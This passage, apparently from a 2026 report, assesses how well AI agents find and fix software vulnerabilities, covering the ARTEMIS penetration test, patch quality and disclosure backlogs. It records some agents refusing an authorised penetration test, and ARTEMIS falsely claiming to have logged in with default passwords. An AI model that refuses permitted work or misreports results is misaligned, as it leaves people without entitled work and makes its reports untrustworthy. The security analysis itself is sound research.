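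Software owners can supply some of what the testing agents lack. *Repairing Broken Access Control in Web Applications with LLMs* (2026) reports that a program's own tests rarely cover the pages and roles involved in access-control flaws. *BACGUARD* (2026) describes a system that blocks forbidden requests as they arrive, and acknowledges that the system needs to know who owns what to work well. For example, a clinic that writes down "receptionists may see names but not letters" gives its tester a way to recognise forbidden access that more computing power cannot provide.

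### NOVA's 14,090 findings

A much larger search suggests that agents find many flaws of this kind in practice. *The Frontier AI Vulnerability Burst* (Zou, 2026) describes NOVA, a system built by Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks. In two months, NOVA searched 3,915 open-source projects and reported 14,090 vulnerabilities. For each one, agents wrote a working demonstration, which the system replayed in a clean environment. People took part only in the final review.

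Only 1,121 of the findings (8.0%) were the kind of flaw fuzzers catch, such as memory errors and inputs that exhaust a program's resources. Broken access control was the main problem in PHP, Java and Python projects.

However, some of the other 92% were within reach of older tools. Conventional code scanners have rules for two of the flaw types included, code injection and path traversal, in which a program can be tricked into opening files outside the permitted folder. The 8% figure also depends on what NOVA searched, because memory errors are concentrated in C and C++ and only 39 of the projects used those languages.

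| Language | Projects | Findings | Findings per project |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go | 1,636 | 3,281 | 2 |
| JavaScript and TypeScript | 2,197 | 2,836 | 1.3 |
| PHP | 17 | 2,740 | 161 |
| C and C++ | 39 | 1,925 | 49 |
| Java and related | 14 | 1,784 | 127 |
| Ruby, Python, Lua, Perl and others | 12 | 1,524 | 127 |

The last four rows cover 82 projects and 57% of the findings. Help Net Security's *Code review used to be the only way to catch these bugs* therefore describes the result as a few big applications "giving up a lot at once". It also notes that Unit 42 has not named any affected project, published a CVE number or said when it reported any of the flaws. Outsiders can't check the total, and Palo Alto Networks benefits commercially from a large one because it sells a service that blocks attacks on flaws before a fix exists. The share of findings rated high or critical also depends on the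 version of the severity scale. It is 28.6% under version 3.1 and 39.7% under version 4.0.

Still, the replayed demonstrations make it unlikely that most of the findings are false. But NOVA appears to have missed many flaws, judging by one of its experiments, in which Unit 42 ran several models on the same 14 projects. The most productive model found 235 flaws, including 185 that no other model found. The least productive found 139, including 93 that no other model found. By capture-recapture reasoning, so little overlap means that many flaws probably remained after all the models had finished.

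### Rare timing and long sequences

Suppose Letterbox lets a patient share a letter through a link that works once. It checks that nobody has used the link, sends the letter and then marks the link as used. If two requests arrive within a few milliseconds, both may pass the check before Letterbox marks the link as used. This is a race condition, a flaw that appears only when events happen in a particular order.

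A test can run the faulty code many times without seeing anything wrong. *Taking Time Out of TOCTOU* (2026) measured how often known races show up by chance in programs that run containers, which are isolated packages of software. (TOCTOU stands for "time of check to time of use", the gap in which the race happens.) For one program, the rate ranged from 0.10% to 1.6% of attempts on identical virtual machines. If q is the chance that one attempt triggers the race, the chance of seeing it at least once in n attempts is:

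1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

If each attempt has a 1.6% chance of revealing the race, 100 attempts reveal it about 80% of the time. If the chance is 0.10%, 100 attempts reveal it less than 10% of the time, and a tester would need about 3,000 attempts for a 95% chance of finding it. The same test on the same code can therefore pass on one machine and fail on another.

Chronos, the tool presented in *Taking Time Out of TOCTOU*, works from a written specification of the race instead of relying on chance to trigger it. In this case it needed 16 trials, regardless of how often the race occurred naturally. But someone has to suspect the race before they can specify it. Fuzzers don't identify suspected races, but a language model can do so by reading the code and finding places where a check and the action it protects are separate steps.

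Models have found old race conditions, usually with a person guiding them. The security company Qualys told Claude Mythos Preview to look for a race resembling Dirty COW, a famous Linux flaw. *RefluXFS* (Callahan, 2026) reports that the model led the researchers to one that had been in the XFS file system for nine years. In July, Infosecurity Magazine's *AI-Assisted Bug Hunt Uncovers Linux Kernel 0-Day in net/sched* reported another race in the kernel, which Lee Jia Jie had found during an internship, his first work on the kernel. Lee's account, *When AI Makes 0-Days Feel Like N-Days* (STAR Labs, 2026), says that AI sped up the discovery but had "clear blind spots", and that he still had to rely on his own judgement.

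Confirming a race condition is often harder than suspecting one. *No, Your Tools Are Not Enough* (2026) reports about 200 distinct crashes in the Linux kernel, found with methods that combine language models and older tools. One crash came from a race in the networking code, and its report included no reliable way to reproduce it. A human expert had to bring in an unrelated part of the kernel to show that an attacker could use the flaw. *Patch-to-PoC* (2026) gave agents 100 known kernel flaws to reproduce. The agents reproduced more than half, but races remained particularly difficult.

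Without a hint, an agent may not test for timing flaws. In *Autonomous LLM Agents & CTFs* (2026), which used practice hacking challenges, Claude Code could have started several helpers to act at the same time, but it never inferred that the race-condition challenge required this. The agents in that study also consistently missed business-logic flaws because they looked for common technical mistakes instead of working out how the application was supposed to behave.

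Flaws that need a long sequence of steps are similarly hard to find, because a random fuzzer almost never produces the whole sequence. A model that understands the protocol can construct it. *Claude Code Found a Linux Vulnerability Hidden for 23 Years* describes a flaw in Linux's file-sharing code that appears only when two clients cooperate in a particular way. Claude found it with the help of a short script that directed it to each source file in the kernel in turn. This required reading code and knowing the protocol. Agents have more difficulty when they must carry out many steps on a running system while keeping track of accounts and data, as the invented order numbers showed.

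### Flaws between systems

Suppose a clinic's Letterbox server accepts administrator commands from any computer on the hospital's internal network, which was reasonable when only staff used it. Later, a technician connects the visitors' Wi-Fi to that network. Letterbox and the Wi-Fi equipment both work as designed, but a visitor can now control Letterbox. An agent that reads Letterbox's source code will not find the problem, because it lies in the connection between the two systems.

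Attackers often use such weaknesses. THE Journal's *Studies Suggest AI Is Accelerating Familiar Cyber Attacks* (2026) describes attacks that use legitimate login systems to gain unauthorised access, and growing criminal activity against cloud services. The published ratings of AI agents mostly don't cover these weaknesses. Lbath and colleagues excluded network configuration from their scale because nobody has a comparable way to check whether a result is correct.

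Some connections between programs are visible in the code. NOVA found 1,280 flaws in packages that other software depends on, and 4,141 cases in which an application could reach one of those flaws through its own code. It produced a working demonstration from the application's side for 2,776 of them. Older dependency scanners only report that a vulnerable package is present, so this is a real advance. (Zou's report leaves unclear whether the 4,141 cases are part of the 14,090. If they are, the number of separate mistakes is closer to 10,000.)

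Passwords, trust between machines and cloud settings exist only in the working network, so a tester has to examine them there. *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (Lin, Jones et al., 2025) compared ten security professionals with several AI agents on a large university's computer science network of about 8,000 machines. Each tester had an ordinary student account. The professionals received $2,000 each and worked for up to ten hours.

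Lin and colleagues built an agent called ARTEMIS for the trial. A supervising model keeps a task list and starts helper agents, up to eight of which ran at once. A separate step checks findings before submission. One version used GPT-5, and another used a mixture of models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Both ran for 16 hours, but only the first ten hours counted.

Each valid finding earned points for its severity and for how hard it was to find and exploit. The table shows some of the 15 results.

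| Rank | Tester | Findings | Valid | Severity | Difficulty | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Best professional | 13 | 100% | 44 | 67.4 | 111.4 |
| 2 | ARTEMIS, mixed models | 11 | 82% | 54 | 41.2 | 95.2 |
| 3 | Second professional | 8 | 100% | 45 | 45.0 | 90.0 |
| 4 | Third professional | 13 | 100% | 64 | 21.8 | 85.8 |
| 7 | ARTEMIS, GPT-5 | 11 | 55% | 29 | 24.2 | 53.2 |
| 11 | Codex, GPT-5 | 7 | 57% | 26 | 12.6 | 38.6 |
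| 13 | Lowest professional | 3 | 100% | 13 | 12.4 | 25.4 |
| 15 | CyAgent, GPT-5 | 5 | 80% | 12 | 7.4 | 19.4 |

ARTEMIS running a mix of models beat nine of the ten professionals. GPT-5's rank depended heavily on the harness. It placed seventh in ARTEMIS, eleventh in OpenAI's Codex and last in CyAgent. Three other agents found nothing. Claude Code and MAPTA refused the task, and Incalmo stalled early. ARTEMIS cost about $18 an hour with GPT-5 and $59 with mixed models, and the higher figure is close to what an average American penetration tester earns.

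Eight of the ten professionals found a way to take control of Windows machines through TinyPilot, a device for operating computers remotely through a web page. The AI agent ARTEMIS couldn't use the graphical page properly and missed this. It searched for known TinyPilot flaws, reported some minor misconfigurations and moved on. It also claimed to have logged in with default passwords when the server had sent it back to the login page.

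Working without a browser helped ARTEMIS in one case. An old management interface on a Dell server used such outdated encryption that modern browsers refused to open it, so the professionals gave up. ARTEMIS connected with a command-line tool and found a flaw there that no person had found.

ARTEMIS was weaker at the work that depends most on connections between systems. After finding a flaw, the best professionals tended to use it to get further into the network, whereas ARTEMIS usually submitted it straight away. When Lin and colleagues gave ARTEMIS hints about four flaws it had missed, it found each of them at least once, so it was able to carry out the attacks but had not recognised the opportunities by itself.

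The ten professionals in the trial found 49 different vulnerabilities between them, but none found more than 13, so an organisation that hired only the best of them would have missed nearly three quarters of what the group found. Most of them reported the same two flaws, but nearly all the others were each found by only one or two people.

These results are limited because ten people are too few for firm statistics and the test was shorter than a normal penetration test, which lasts one or two weeks. The university's staff also knew about the test and approved suspicious actions they would otherwise have blocked, so the agents did not have to avoid detection. OpenAI gave the project an unrestricted gift, though its Codex did not perform especially well.

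The models are also well over a year old. Later tests of commercial agents, including Doyensec's comparison, did not repeat this contest against people on a live network. The clearest sign of progress is the July accident with OpenAI's agents, which shows that newer agents can get from one system into another. It doesn't show how many weak connections they would miss in an ordinary company.

### Parts the tester cannot see

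Makers of closed software usually publish only compiled code, the machine instructions produced from the source. Compiling removes most of the names and comments that help a reader understand a program. Firmware, the software built into devices such as routers and printers, is usually published the same way. If Letterbox prints letters through a closed printer driver, its developers can test their own code thoroughly and still miss a flaw in the driver.

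Older tools can fuzz closed-source programs, but they get less information about which parts of the program an input has reached. Language models also lose some of their advantage without source code. According to VPN Central's *AI-powered exploitation could erase the patch window defenders rely on*, the frontier models that Unit 42 tested for *Fracturing Software Security With Frontier AI Models* did very well on source code, but the improvement on compiled code was much smaller. Yang and colleagues measured a similar effect in web applications, where their agents succeeded in 11% of attempts without the source code and 18% with it.

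This weakness affects the clinic more than the maker of the printer driver, because the maker has the source code and can run the best agents on it. Without the source code, the clinic has to trust the maker or test from outside, as ARTEMIS did with the old Dell server.

Automated testing can also miss side channels, which reveal a secret through something like the time a computation takes. If Letterbox compares a secret code one character at a time and stops at the first mistake, a guess that starts correctly takes slightly longer to reject. An agent could spot that pattern by reading the source code. But some leaks come from the way a processor handles data and do not appear in any source code, so finding them requires measurements on the actual hardware.

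Neither NOVA nor Yang and colleagues tested hardware, and researchers have generally paid less attention to closed code. In *LLM-Based Agents for Software and Systems Security* (2026), a survey of research on security agents, reverse engineering (working out what a compiled program does) and access-control testing are among the less common uses. This lack of attention may also have slowed progress in access-control testing.

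### A design that is wrong

An agent like ABSENTIA can miss flaws in the design itself, because it works out the intended rule from the code and looks for places that break it. Suppose Letterbox lets patients who forget their passwords log in with their name and date of birth. A relative or colleague could easily get in, but the code does exactly what the designers wanted, so the agent may find that every page follows the rule.

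Even experts can design cryptographic protocols with flaws that automated testing misses. In 1978, Roger Needham and Michael Schroeder published a protocol that lets two computers prove their identities to each other. In 1995, Gavin Lowe showed that a dishonest participant could pass messages between two others and impersonate one of them. Even a perfect implementation would have had this flaw, and a fuzzer would have detected only two computers exchanging valid messages.

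Older automated tools could find some flaws of this kind. Lowe used a model checker, a program that goes through every possible sequence of events in a simplified system, to find the attack and check his repair. This worked because he had written down both the design and the property it should have. Language models could help by writing such descriptions for the many systems that have none, but someone would still have to decide whether the stated property is the right one.

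AI has found at least one flaw that came from design choices over several years. *Copy Fail*, a flaw in the Linux kernel's encryption interface, let an ordinary user take full control of a machine. According to the personal blog post *AI Found the Bugs Humans Missed for 30 Years*, it arose from three changes that were each reasonable on their own, and the security company Theori found it in about an hour with its AI tool. Finding this flaw was easier than judging a whole design because the kernel already had a clear rule that users must not change files they may only read, and the combined changes broke it.

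### Flaws hidden on purpose

Unlike accidental flaws, deliberate ones can be hidden where nobody is looking. In December 2024, attackers broke into the system that built releases of Ultralytics, a Python project for analysing images. They inserted malicious code into the packages that users downloaded (Kumari, *AI makes finding open source flaws easier*). The project withdrew four releases.

An agent that searched only the project's source code could not have found the malicious code, because the attackers added it later. A tester could compare the published package with one built separately from the same source and investigate any difference. This method doesn't require AI, but it works only if two builds of the same source normally produce the same files.

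An agent can read malicious code that is in the source, but the code may look like an innocent mistake or like correct code. *Hardening JavaScript Programs against LLM-Based Vulnerability Detection* shows that people can deliberately make code harder for AI reviewers to analyse. An agent's recall on accidental flaws is therefore weak evidence of how well it would find deliberately hidden ones. A fair test would need people to hide flaws from a particular agent and keep trying after it catches them.

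### How far Mozilla's claim reaches

Mozilla says it has found no category of vulnerability that people can find and Mythos Preview can't. This may well be true of Firefox without contradicting the findings above. Mozilla gave the model the source code of one browser, whose security rules are largely public and the same for every user, so the model does not have to guess what rules a particular organization, such as a clinic, wanted. Searching the browser's code also does not involve a company's passwords or the trust between its servers.

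A model can find examples of every kind of flaw and still miss most flaws of one kind. ABSENTIA and the agents that Yang and colleagues tested all found access-control flaws, but they missed between a third and nearly all of the flaws in their tests. Mythos Preview was not among those agents, so it might do much better on the same flaws.

Zou, whose company also benefits from impressive results, is more cautious than Mozilla. He writes that the best human researchers still lead in unusual intuition and in combining flaws into complex attacks. The security researcher Thomas Ptacek is closer to Mozilla's position, calling AI discovery "a superset of both fuzzing and static analysis" in InfoQ (2026). Static analysis is the kind of pattern search that CodeQL does. Ptacek's phrase fairly describes the range of flaws that agents can find, but fuzzers are still worth running because they can try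 millions of inputs while an agent reads a few files.

### Overtaken, partly covered and still weak

AI agents can now find missing access checks, at least when they have the source code and work through every route. For these flaws, the older view that automated tools need an error signal no longer holds. Agents also find some flaws involving other business rules, but they often fail to work out what the owner intended.

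Automated testing also partly covers race conditions and flaws that take a long sequence of steps to trigger. Agents can spot a possible race condition by reading the code, but they often need a hint to look for one and help to confirm it. Flaws between systems are also only partly covered. ARTEMIS competed well with professionals on a live network but rarely followed one flaw to the next.

Automated testing is still weak at finding flaws in closed-source components and hardware, design flaws, and deliberately hidden flaws. Access to source code would remove much of the difficulty with closed-source components. The other three areas count as weak partly because AI agents have not been tested on them, and good results on ordinary software are a poor reason to assume they would do well there.

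## From a confirmed flaw to a correct fix

A confirmed flaw stays exploitable until developers triage the report and write, review and release a fix. The work may take only a day or two, but weeks can pass before each step.

### Where reports wait

Suppose Letterbox's maker can fix 5 flaws a week, and AI agents raise the number of valid reports from 4 a week to 12. After ten weeks, 70 reports are waiting, and a new one has 14 weeks of work ahead of it. Even if a coding agent doubles the maker's pace to 10 a week, the backlog grows by 2 a week. Developers will move severe flaws to the front, so flaws with low severity ratings wait longest.

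Invalid reports use up the same people's time. In 2025, when about 5% of the reports to curl were valid, its maintainers had to read about 20 reports to find each real flaw. At an hour per report, that is 20 hours before anyone starts on the fix. Stenberg closed curl's bug bounty in January 2026, so people could no longer earn money there by guessing. Lbath and colleagues report that by October he was describing a high volume of good reports. Good reports are more useful, but each one also creates repair work. OpenSSL, a widely used cryptography library, has had about 400 reports for 43 CVE records, or roughly nine for each.

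By May, several open-source maintainers had told Anthropic that they were severely short of capacity, and some had asked it to report flaws more slowly because they needed time to design patches. High- and critical-severity flaws from its scan took two weeks to patch on average. Anthropic now considers how many reports a project is already handling before it sends more, according to its *About this dashboard* (2026). This gives maintainers more time, but it also means that Anthropic knows about flaws it has not yet reported to them.

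Companies that search their own code avoid much of this wait because they employ the people who fix it and don't have to negotiate with an outside finder. Anthropic's customers used its Claude Security tool to patch more than 2,100 vulnerabilities in the three weeks after its launch. Anthropic says they were faster than open-source projects largely because they own the code. When OpenAI mobilised more than 250 people to search and repair its own systems, they closed 53 urgent or high-priority issues on the first day, according to OpenAI's *The defender’s window is closing*.

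### Fix rates by route

Lbath and colleagues compared how many reports led to a fix, depending on how the finder reached the owner of the code.

| Route | Programme | Date | Reports | Fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Built into the project's workflow | OSS-Fuzz, within 90 days | 2021 | 23,907 | 71% |
| Curated reports to outside maintainers | Project Zero | 2019–2021 | 376 | 93% |
| | Big Sleep | October 2026 | 87 | 94% |
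| | FuzzingBrain | February 2026 | 62 | 58% |
| Bulk reports to outside maintainers | syzbot, within 90 days | 2019–2023 | 8,387 | 26% |
| | Patch the Planet | November 2026 | 2,118 | 24% |
| | Anthropic, after a security firm's review | November 2026 | 1,871 | 25% |
| | Anthropic, sent directly | November 2026 | 3,216 | 5% |
| | XBOW on HackerOne | June 2025 | 1,060 | 12% |

Maintainers fixed 58 to 94% of the flaws that reached them through their own workflow or in small, carefully chosen batches, but only 5 to 26% of those that arrived in bulk. This gap existed before AI agents were searching for flaws, when maintainers fixed 26% of the flaws reported by Syzbot, a service that fuzzes the Linux kernel and reports the crashes automatically.

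The programmes in the table differ in their targets and in the severity, validity and age of their reports, so the table does not prove that sending fewer reports would get a larger share of them fixed. Project Zero, a team of expert researchers at Google, picked important targets and gave each flaw a lot of attention. XBOW's 12% is based on a total that includes reports the organisations had rejected and others still open when XBOW published its count. Curation may help, but part of the gap probably comes from curators choosing flaws that maintainers would have fixed anyway.

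OSS-Fuzz is also the only programme in its row, and its figure is from 2021. Lbath and colleagues add that three vendors recently scanned their own code and then shipped many times more fixes than before. That supports the idea that AI discovery helps most when whoever finds a flaw can also fix it, but a count of fixes doesn't show how many flaws those vendors found and didn't fix.

### Anthropic's reports since May

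Only 75 of Anthropic's 530 serious reports had led to a patch by 22 May, partly because of unexpired 90-day periods. Anthropic also said that some maintainers fix flaws without announcing it, and that its reports were adding to the work of people who already had too much to do.

Anthropic (2026) tracks later progress on a public dashboard. Its headline figures cover flaws of every severity, so they don't continue the series that began with 75 of 530. For flaws of every severity, the total reported by the same day was 1,596, a figure Coopersmith (2026) passed on to a security mailing list in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*. Maintainers had patched 97 of them.

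| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Patched | 97 | 629 |
| Share patched | 6% | 12% |
| Reported but not patched | 1,499 | 4,458 |

Over 164 days, the number of unpatched flaws tripled even though the share of patched flaws doubled. Anthropic's total grew by about 21 reports a day, while the number of patches grew by about 3 a day.

The 90-day period no longer explains much of this. Even if all 629 patches had gone to flaws reported by 22 May, about 60% of those flaws would still have had no known patch in November. The true share may be somewhat lower, because Anthropic has since removed duplicates and withdrawn findings from its totals, and it may have missed unannounced fixes. Other errors would make it higher. VulnCheck, a company that tracks vulnerabilities, noticed that several patches on Anthropic's list seemed to be older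 than Anthropic's report. In an OpenSSL case, AISLE had found the flaw and supplied a fix well before Anthropic reported it.

Maintainers had patched 25% of the flaws that a security firm reviewed before Anthropic reported them, compared with 5% of those that Anthropic reported directly. Severity is a simpler explanation for the difference than the review, though the review may have made the reports easier to act on. In May, only 175 of the 1,129 direct reports (16%) were of serious flaws. Subtracting the direct reports from the totals leaves 467 reviewed reports, of which about 355 (76%) were of serious flaws. By then, maintainers had patched 14% of the serious flaws and about 2% of the others. The age of the reports doesn't explain the difference, since a larger share of the direct reports dates from before late May.

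Many more flaws have not yet been reported to a maintainer. By November, Anthropic's models had produced 37,966 candidates, of which the outside firms had reviewed 6,376 and confirmed 6,009. Anthropic had reported only 1,862 findings through this route. Some of the other 4,147 confirmed findings are duplicates or problems maintainers are unlikely to fix, but Anthropic says many are real flaws it hasn't had the capacity to report.

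Anthropic already publishes hashes of its confidential findings and releases the details behind each hash when the disclosure period ends. It had published 7,349 hashes by November.

### Sending the patch with the report

Patch the Planet is meant to reduce maintainers' work. OpenAI runs it with the security company Trail of Bits, whose engineers check each finding before it goes to a maintainer and help write the patch and its tests (OpenAI's *Patch the Planet*). By the time it started in June, with more than 30 projects, the engineers had proposed 64 changes and maintainers had merged 37 of them, according to Trail of Bits' *Introducing Patch the Planet* (2026). Some of those changes added tests, fuzzing or features the maintainers had wanted for a while.

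A later count by Trail of Bits covers 2,036 possible bugs in 70 codebases. Maintainers had merged a fix for 466, and another 213 fixes were waiting for them. The remaining 1,357 had no fix under way, although maintainers may have closed some of those reports during triage.

Maintainers had merged 69% of the proposed fixes, but only 23% of all the reports had led to a merged fix. This suggests that maintainers accept most patches they receive, and that most unfixed reports are waiting for someone to write and check a patch. The engineers may have started with the flaws that were easiest to fix, in which case the 69% would fall as they work through the rest.

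Fixing the flaws can also take less work than the number of reports suggests. Dozens of the reports concern Scapy, a tool for capturing and building network traffic, and many of those describe different malformed messages that stop a capture. If several share a cause, a developer could fix them with one change to how Scapy handles errors, the kind of repair Gaynor recommends.

### How an agent writes and checks a patch

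An agent first runs the proof of vulnerability on an isolated copy of the program to establish what a successful repair should change. It then traces the failure to the mistake that caused it. For the Letterbox flaw, it would follow the request from the web page to the routine that loads the letter and look for where an ownership check belongs. It writes the change, rebuilds the program and reruns the proof, which should now fail. Finally, it runs the project's own tests to check whether the change broke anything else.

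Better systems add further checks. Google's CodeMender agent tests whether each patch removes the root cause without breaking other functions, and forwards only those that pass both tests. By October 2025, it had contributed 72 security fixes to open-source projects, according to Lbath and colleagues. OpenAI's Defense Factory, an internal system for continuously finding and repairing flaws, uses agents to test each patch against running services. People review the important changes before deployment. The design also calls for testing the fix after deployment, since a merged patch may not yet have reached every server.

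Meta's *AutoPatchBench* (2025), a benchmark for AI-written fixes, uses two checks beyond the original proof. It fuzzes the patched program, because a slightly different input may still trigger the flaw. It also uses differential testing, which runs two versions of a program on the same inputs and looks for differences. A benchmark can compare the agent's patch with the developers' fix. A newly found flaw has no such fix, but a tester can still compare the program before and after the patch on ordinary inputs, where the results should be the same.

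### Why passing the tests is not enough

A patch can pass every available test and still be wrong. Suppose the Letterbox proof logs in as one patient and opens another patient's letter through the web page. Letterbox also offers each letter as a PDF through a separate page that uses the same loading routine. Receptionists print letters for patients who ask. The project's tests cover only patients reading their own letters on the web page.

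| Patch | Proof of vulnerability | Project's tests | Actual result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check ownership on the web page | Fails, as it should | Pass | Patients can still read strangers' letters as PDFs |
| Let only the patient load a letter | Fails, as it should | Pass | Receptionists can't print letters |
| Let the patient and authorised staff load a letter | Fails, as it should | Pass | Correct |

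An automatic check that uses only the proof of the flaw and the existing tests can't distinguish a complete fix from a partial one. In *CVE-Bench*, Gatti describes an agent's patch that looked complete but left the same flaw open in another branch of the code. Several models repeatedly made this mistake in an experiment with 20 published vulnerabilities. Gatti scored the agents with security tests derived from the maintainers' fixes, but a newly found flaw has no such tests yet.

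An incomplete fix can be more dangerous than no fix. The developer closes the report and tells users they are safe, while anyone who reads the patch learns where to look for the part of the flaw it missed.

Maintainers also reject patches that work, often because the code is hard to maintain. In METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), four maintainers judged 296 AI-written changes for ordinary software problems. They also judged 47 human-written changes that the projects had merged, and approved only 68% of those. A rejection is therefore an unreliable sign that a patch is wrong, and a fair assessment of AI patches needs human patches for comparison.

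### How often AI-written patches are right

Published results range from 17% to more than 99%, mostly because they measure different things.

GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol fixed 81 to 84% of the real vulnerabilities in the PatchEval benchmark. The open-weight model DeepSeek V4 Flash fixed 80%, so restricting the best models would do little to hold back this kind of patching. Team Atlanta, which built Atlantis, tested coding agents on 63 flaws in *Patching Vulnerabilities with Coding Agents in 2026*. The best agents of early 2026 repaired about 45 of them correctly (71%) and the weakest about 36 (57%). Somebody had already explained and fixed the flaws in both sets, and Team Atlanta says it chose its flaws for variety instead of difficulty.

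1Password, which makes a password manager, got much worse results with flaws it chose as complex and novel. Its researchers had language models write more than 6,000 patches for six flaws, according to eSecurity Planet's *1Password Finds AI Security Patches Fail More Than Half the Time*. When the models received a mixture of right and wrong information about a flaw, an average of 26% of their patches removed it without weakening security elsewhere or changing the program wrongly (1Password's *How information quality impacts LLMs' ability to patch complex, novel vulnerabilities* (2026)). The other percentages 1Password has published from this research are consistent if each group of patches below excludes the ones above it.

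| Result | Share of patches |
|---|---|
| Left the flaw, added a new one, or both | 54% |
| Fixed the flaw but changed how the program works | 20% |
| Fixed the flaw but in a fragile way | 9% |
| Fixed the flaw robustly | 17% |

A fragile patch adds a defensive check and leaves the underlying mistake in place. In Letterbox, for example, a developer could shorten long photo names before they reach the faulty copying routine. That stops the attack, but the flaw becomes exploitable again as soon as another page passes text to the same routine.

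Critics have attacked the study since it appeared in August. Trail of Bits, which has an interest because it produces AI-assisted patches with OpenAI, wrote that the benchmark "misrepresents AI patching" and answered with its own data on patches by people and agents. *Disinformation Pushed by 1Password*, a post on the security blog flyingpenguin, objects that the automatic grader was wrong about a third of the time and that the study never measured how often people get the same fixes right. People did make mistakes on these flaws. The kernel's maintainers released a faulty fix, and freenginx's maintainers released one that let a client crash the web server.

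The lack of a human comparison is a serious weakness, because many developers may also fail to fix the flaws that the models could not fix. Six flaws are also too few to represent software in general, however many patches the models write for each. 1Password's researchers acknowledge that their restrictions may have limited the tools. In November they changed the paper's title, which had referred to vulnerability patches in general in August, to refer to "complex, novel vulnerabilities", a narrower claim that is easier to defend. The study is good evidence that a model can write many convincing but wrong patches for a difficult flaw, particularly when its instructions contain errors, but it is weak evidence about the average flaw.

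OpenAI reports the best result, from its Defense Factory. Codex wrote all the patches, and OpenAI later undid 0.53% of them. Lbath and colleagues use this figure to rate patching as expert level for systems available to selected partners, but the evidence for that rating seems thin. The figure is self-reported, and OpenAI does not give the number of fixes or say how long it watched them. Engineers also usually undo a change because it breaks something, so they would have no reason to undo a patch that leaves half of the flaw open while the service runs normally. The rate therefore shows that the patches rarely caused visible trouble, but not that they removed the flaws.

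People sometimes write incomplete fixes too. Lbath and colleagues cite a 2017 study by Li and Paxson, which found that about 7% of 4,080 security fixes did not fully remove the vulnerability. The real share was probably higher, because an incomplete fix looks complete until someone notices the remaining flaw. If the same rate applied to the 629 patched flaws on Anthropic's dashboard, about 44 of them would still be exploitable in some way.

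None of the AI figures is directly comparable with the 7%. Li and Paxson studied fixes that projects had adopted, whereas 1Password judged patches before any maintainer had reviewed them, and a maintainer would have caught some of the bad ones. A fair comparison would follow AI-written and human-written fixes for similar flaws for a few years after release and count how many needed a second repair. Nobody appears to have published one. CodeMender's figure of 72 accepted fixes doesn't provide this comparison, because it doesn't show how many patches maintainers rejected or how many accepted ones, if any, later proved incomplete.

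Older models could also introduce vulnerabilities while fixing ordinary bugs. *Are AI-Generated Fixes Secure?* (2025) covers more than 20,000 software issues and found that Llama 3.3, working alone, introduced nearly nine times as many new vulnerabilities as the developers did. That model is far behind current ones, so the ratio is weak evidence about today's agents, but the result is a reason to scan a patch for new flaws as well as for the old one.

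A second model can catch some bad patches. On one benchmark, an AI judge agreed with a careful human reading in 85% of cases. Suppose that 70 of 100 patches are correct and that the judge is right 85% of the time about both good and bad patches. It would accept about 60 good patches and 4 or 5 bad ones, so 93% of the accepted patches would be correct, up from 70% before judging. It would also reject about 10 good patches. The improvement would be smaller if the judge missed the same problems as the model that wrote the patch, which is likely when both come from the same family.

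### Why the time to fix has hardly changed

Lbath and colleagues looked for signs that software makers are releasing fixes sooner, as might be expected if agents can write patches in minutes. In 1,417 advisories from the Zero Day Initiative, which passes researchers' findings to makers and publishes the dates, the median time from report to released fix was between 96 and 119 days in every year from 2016 to 2026.

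The programme gives makers 120 days, and the median time to a fix has always been just under that. A maker that plans its work around the deadline will release the fix at about the same time even if a developer finishes the patch earlier. Writing the patch is also a small part of the total. If a fix takes 105 days and a developer spends 5 of them writing the patch, an agent that halves the writing time saves two and a half days. The maker still has to triage the report, review the patch, test it on every supported version, and wait for the next scheduled release.

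The figure also doesn't reflect a growing backlog, because it includes only flaws that makers have fixed. If a maker fixes ten flaws in about 100 days each, then receives 50 more reports and never deals with them, the median stays at about 100 days. The thousands of unpatched flaws on Anthropic's dashboard would not affect a figure calculated this way.

No advisory in the sample credits an AI system, either. The sample therefore shows how makers treat conventional reports, which AI affects only indirectly, by taking up the same developers' time or by helping them. These two effects may have cancelled each other out so far. In the latest quarter, the median rose to 148 days, the highest in the series and well past the deadline. This could be the first sign that makers are falling behind, but it could also be chance, because the data for that quarter cover only six weeks and 28 fixed flaws.

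Google's Chrome developers have become a little faster at fixing flaws reported by outsiders, taking a median of 50 days from 2020 to 2023, 44 days in 2025, and 36 to 45 days in 2026. For reports that named an AI system as the finder, the median was 16 to 26 days. Those reports may have included better proofs or described more urgent flaws, and Lbath and colleagues did not separate these explanations. Still, a well-staffed maker can fix an AI-found flaw in under four weeks, about a quarter of the typical time for the Zero Day Initiative.

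## From a published fix to a protected system

A fix protects only the machines that have it. It also makes the others easier to attack, because anyone can compare the old and new versions and see what changed. The few lines added in Letterbox 2.1 show which check is missing at every clinic that still runs version 2.0. Before the release, an attacker had to search the whole program without knowing whether it had a flaw.

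Security researchers call this comparison patch diffing. It also works on closed software, though compiled code is harder to read. Open-source projects often reveal their fixes before releasing them to users. According to KIberblick's *Offenes Modell macht Patches zu Exploits* (2026), Mozilla puts security fixes into Firefox's public source code before it ships the version that contains them, and describes them there as ordinary improvements. Mozilla also normally keeps the bug report private for months after a fix, to protect people who update slowly (Mozilla, *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview*, 2026). Anyone can still read the changed code, even though these precautions hide the explanation for it.

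Each fix that is public but not yet installed gives attackers an opening, so a software maker that fixes more flaws has more openings at once. The number on a typical day is roughly the fixes per day multiplied by the delay in days. In *Measuring LLMs’ impact on N-day exploits*, Xiao, Abbott and colleagues (2026) report a median delay of 19 days between publication and release for 18 fixes to Firefox's JavaScript engine, the part that runs programs in web pages. Mozilla fixed 21.5 Firefox vulnerabilities a month in 2025. If every fix took 19 days to release, about 14 would have been public but unreleased on a typical day that year. At the April 2026 rate of 423 fixes a month, about 268 would be. To get back to 14 at that rate, Mozilla would have to release each fix within about a day.

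Attackers with a similar model could have found some of those Firefox flaws on their own, so leaving the flaws unfixed would be worse. But publishing the fixes gives hundreds of hints at a time to attackers who could never have found the flaws themselves, and they need only a few of those hints to be useful.

### What a model can build from a fix

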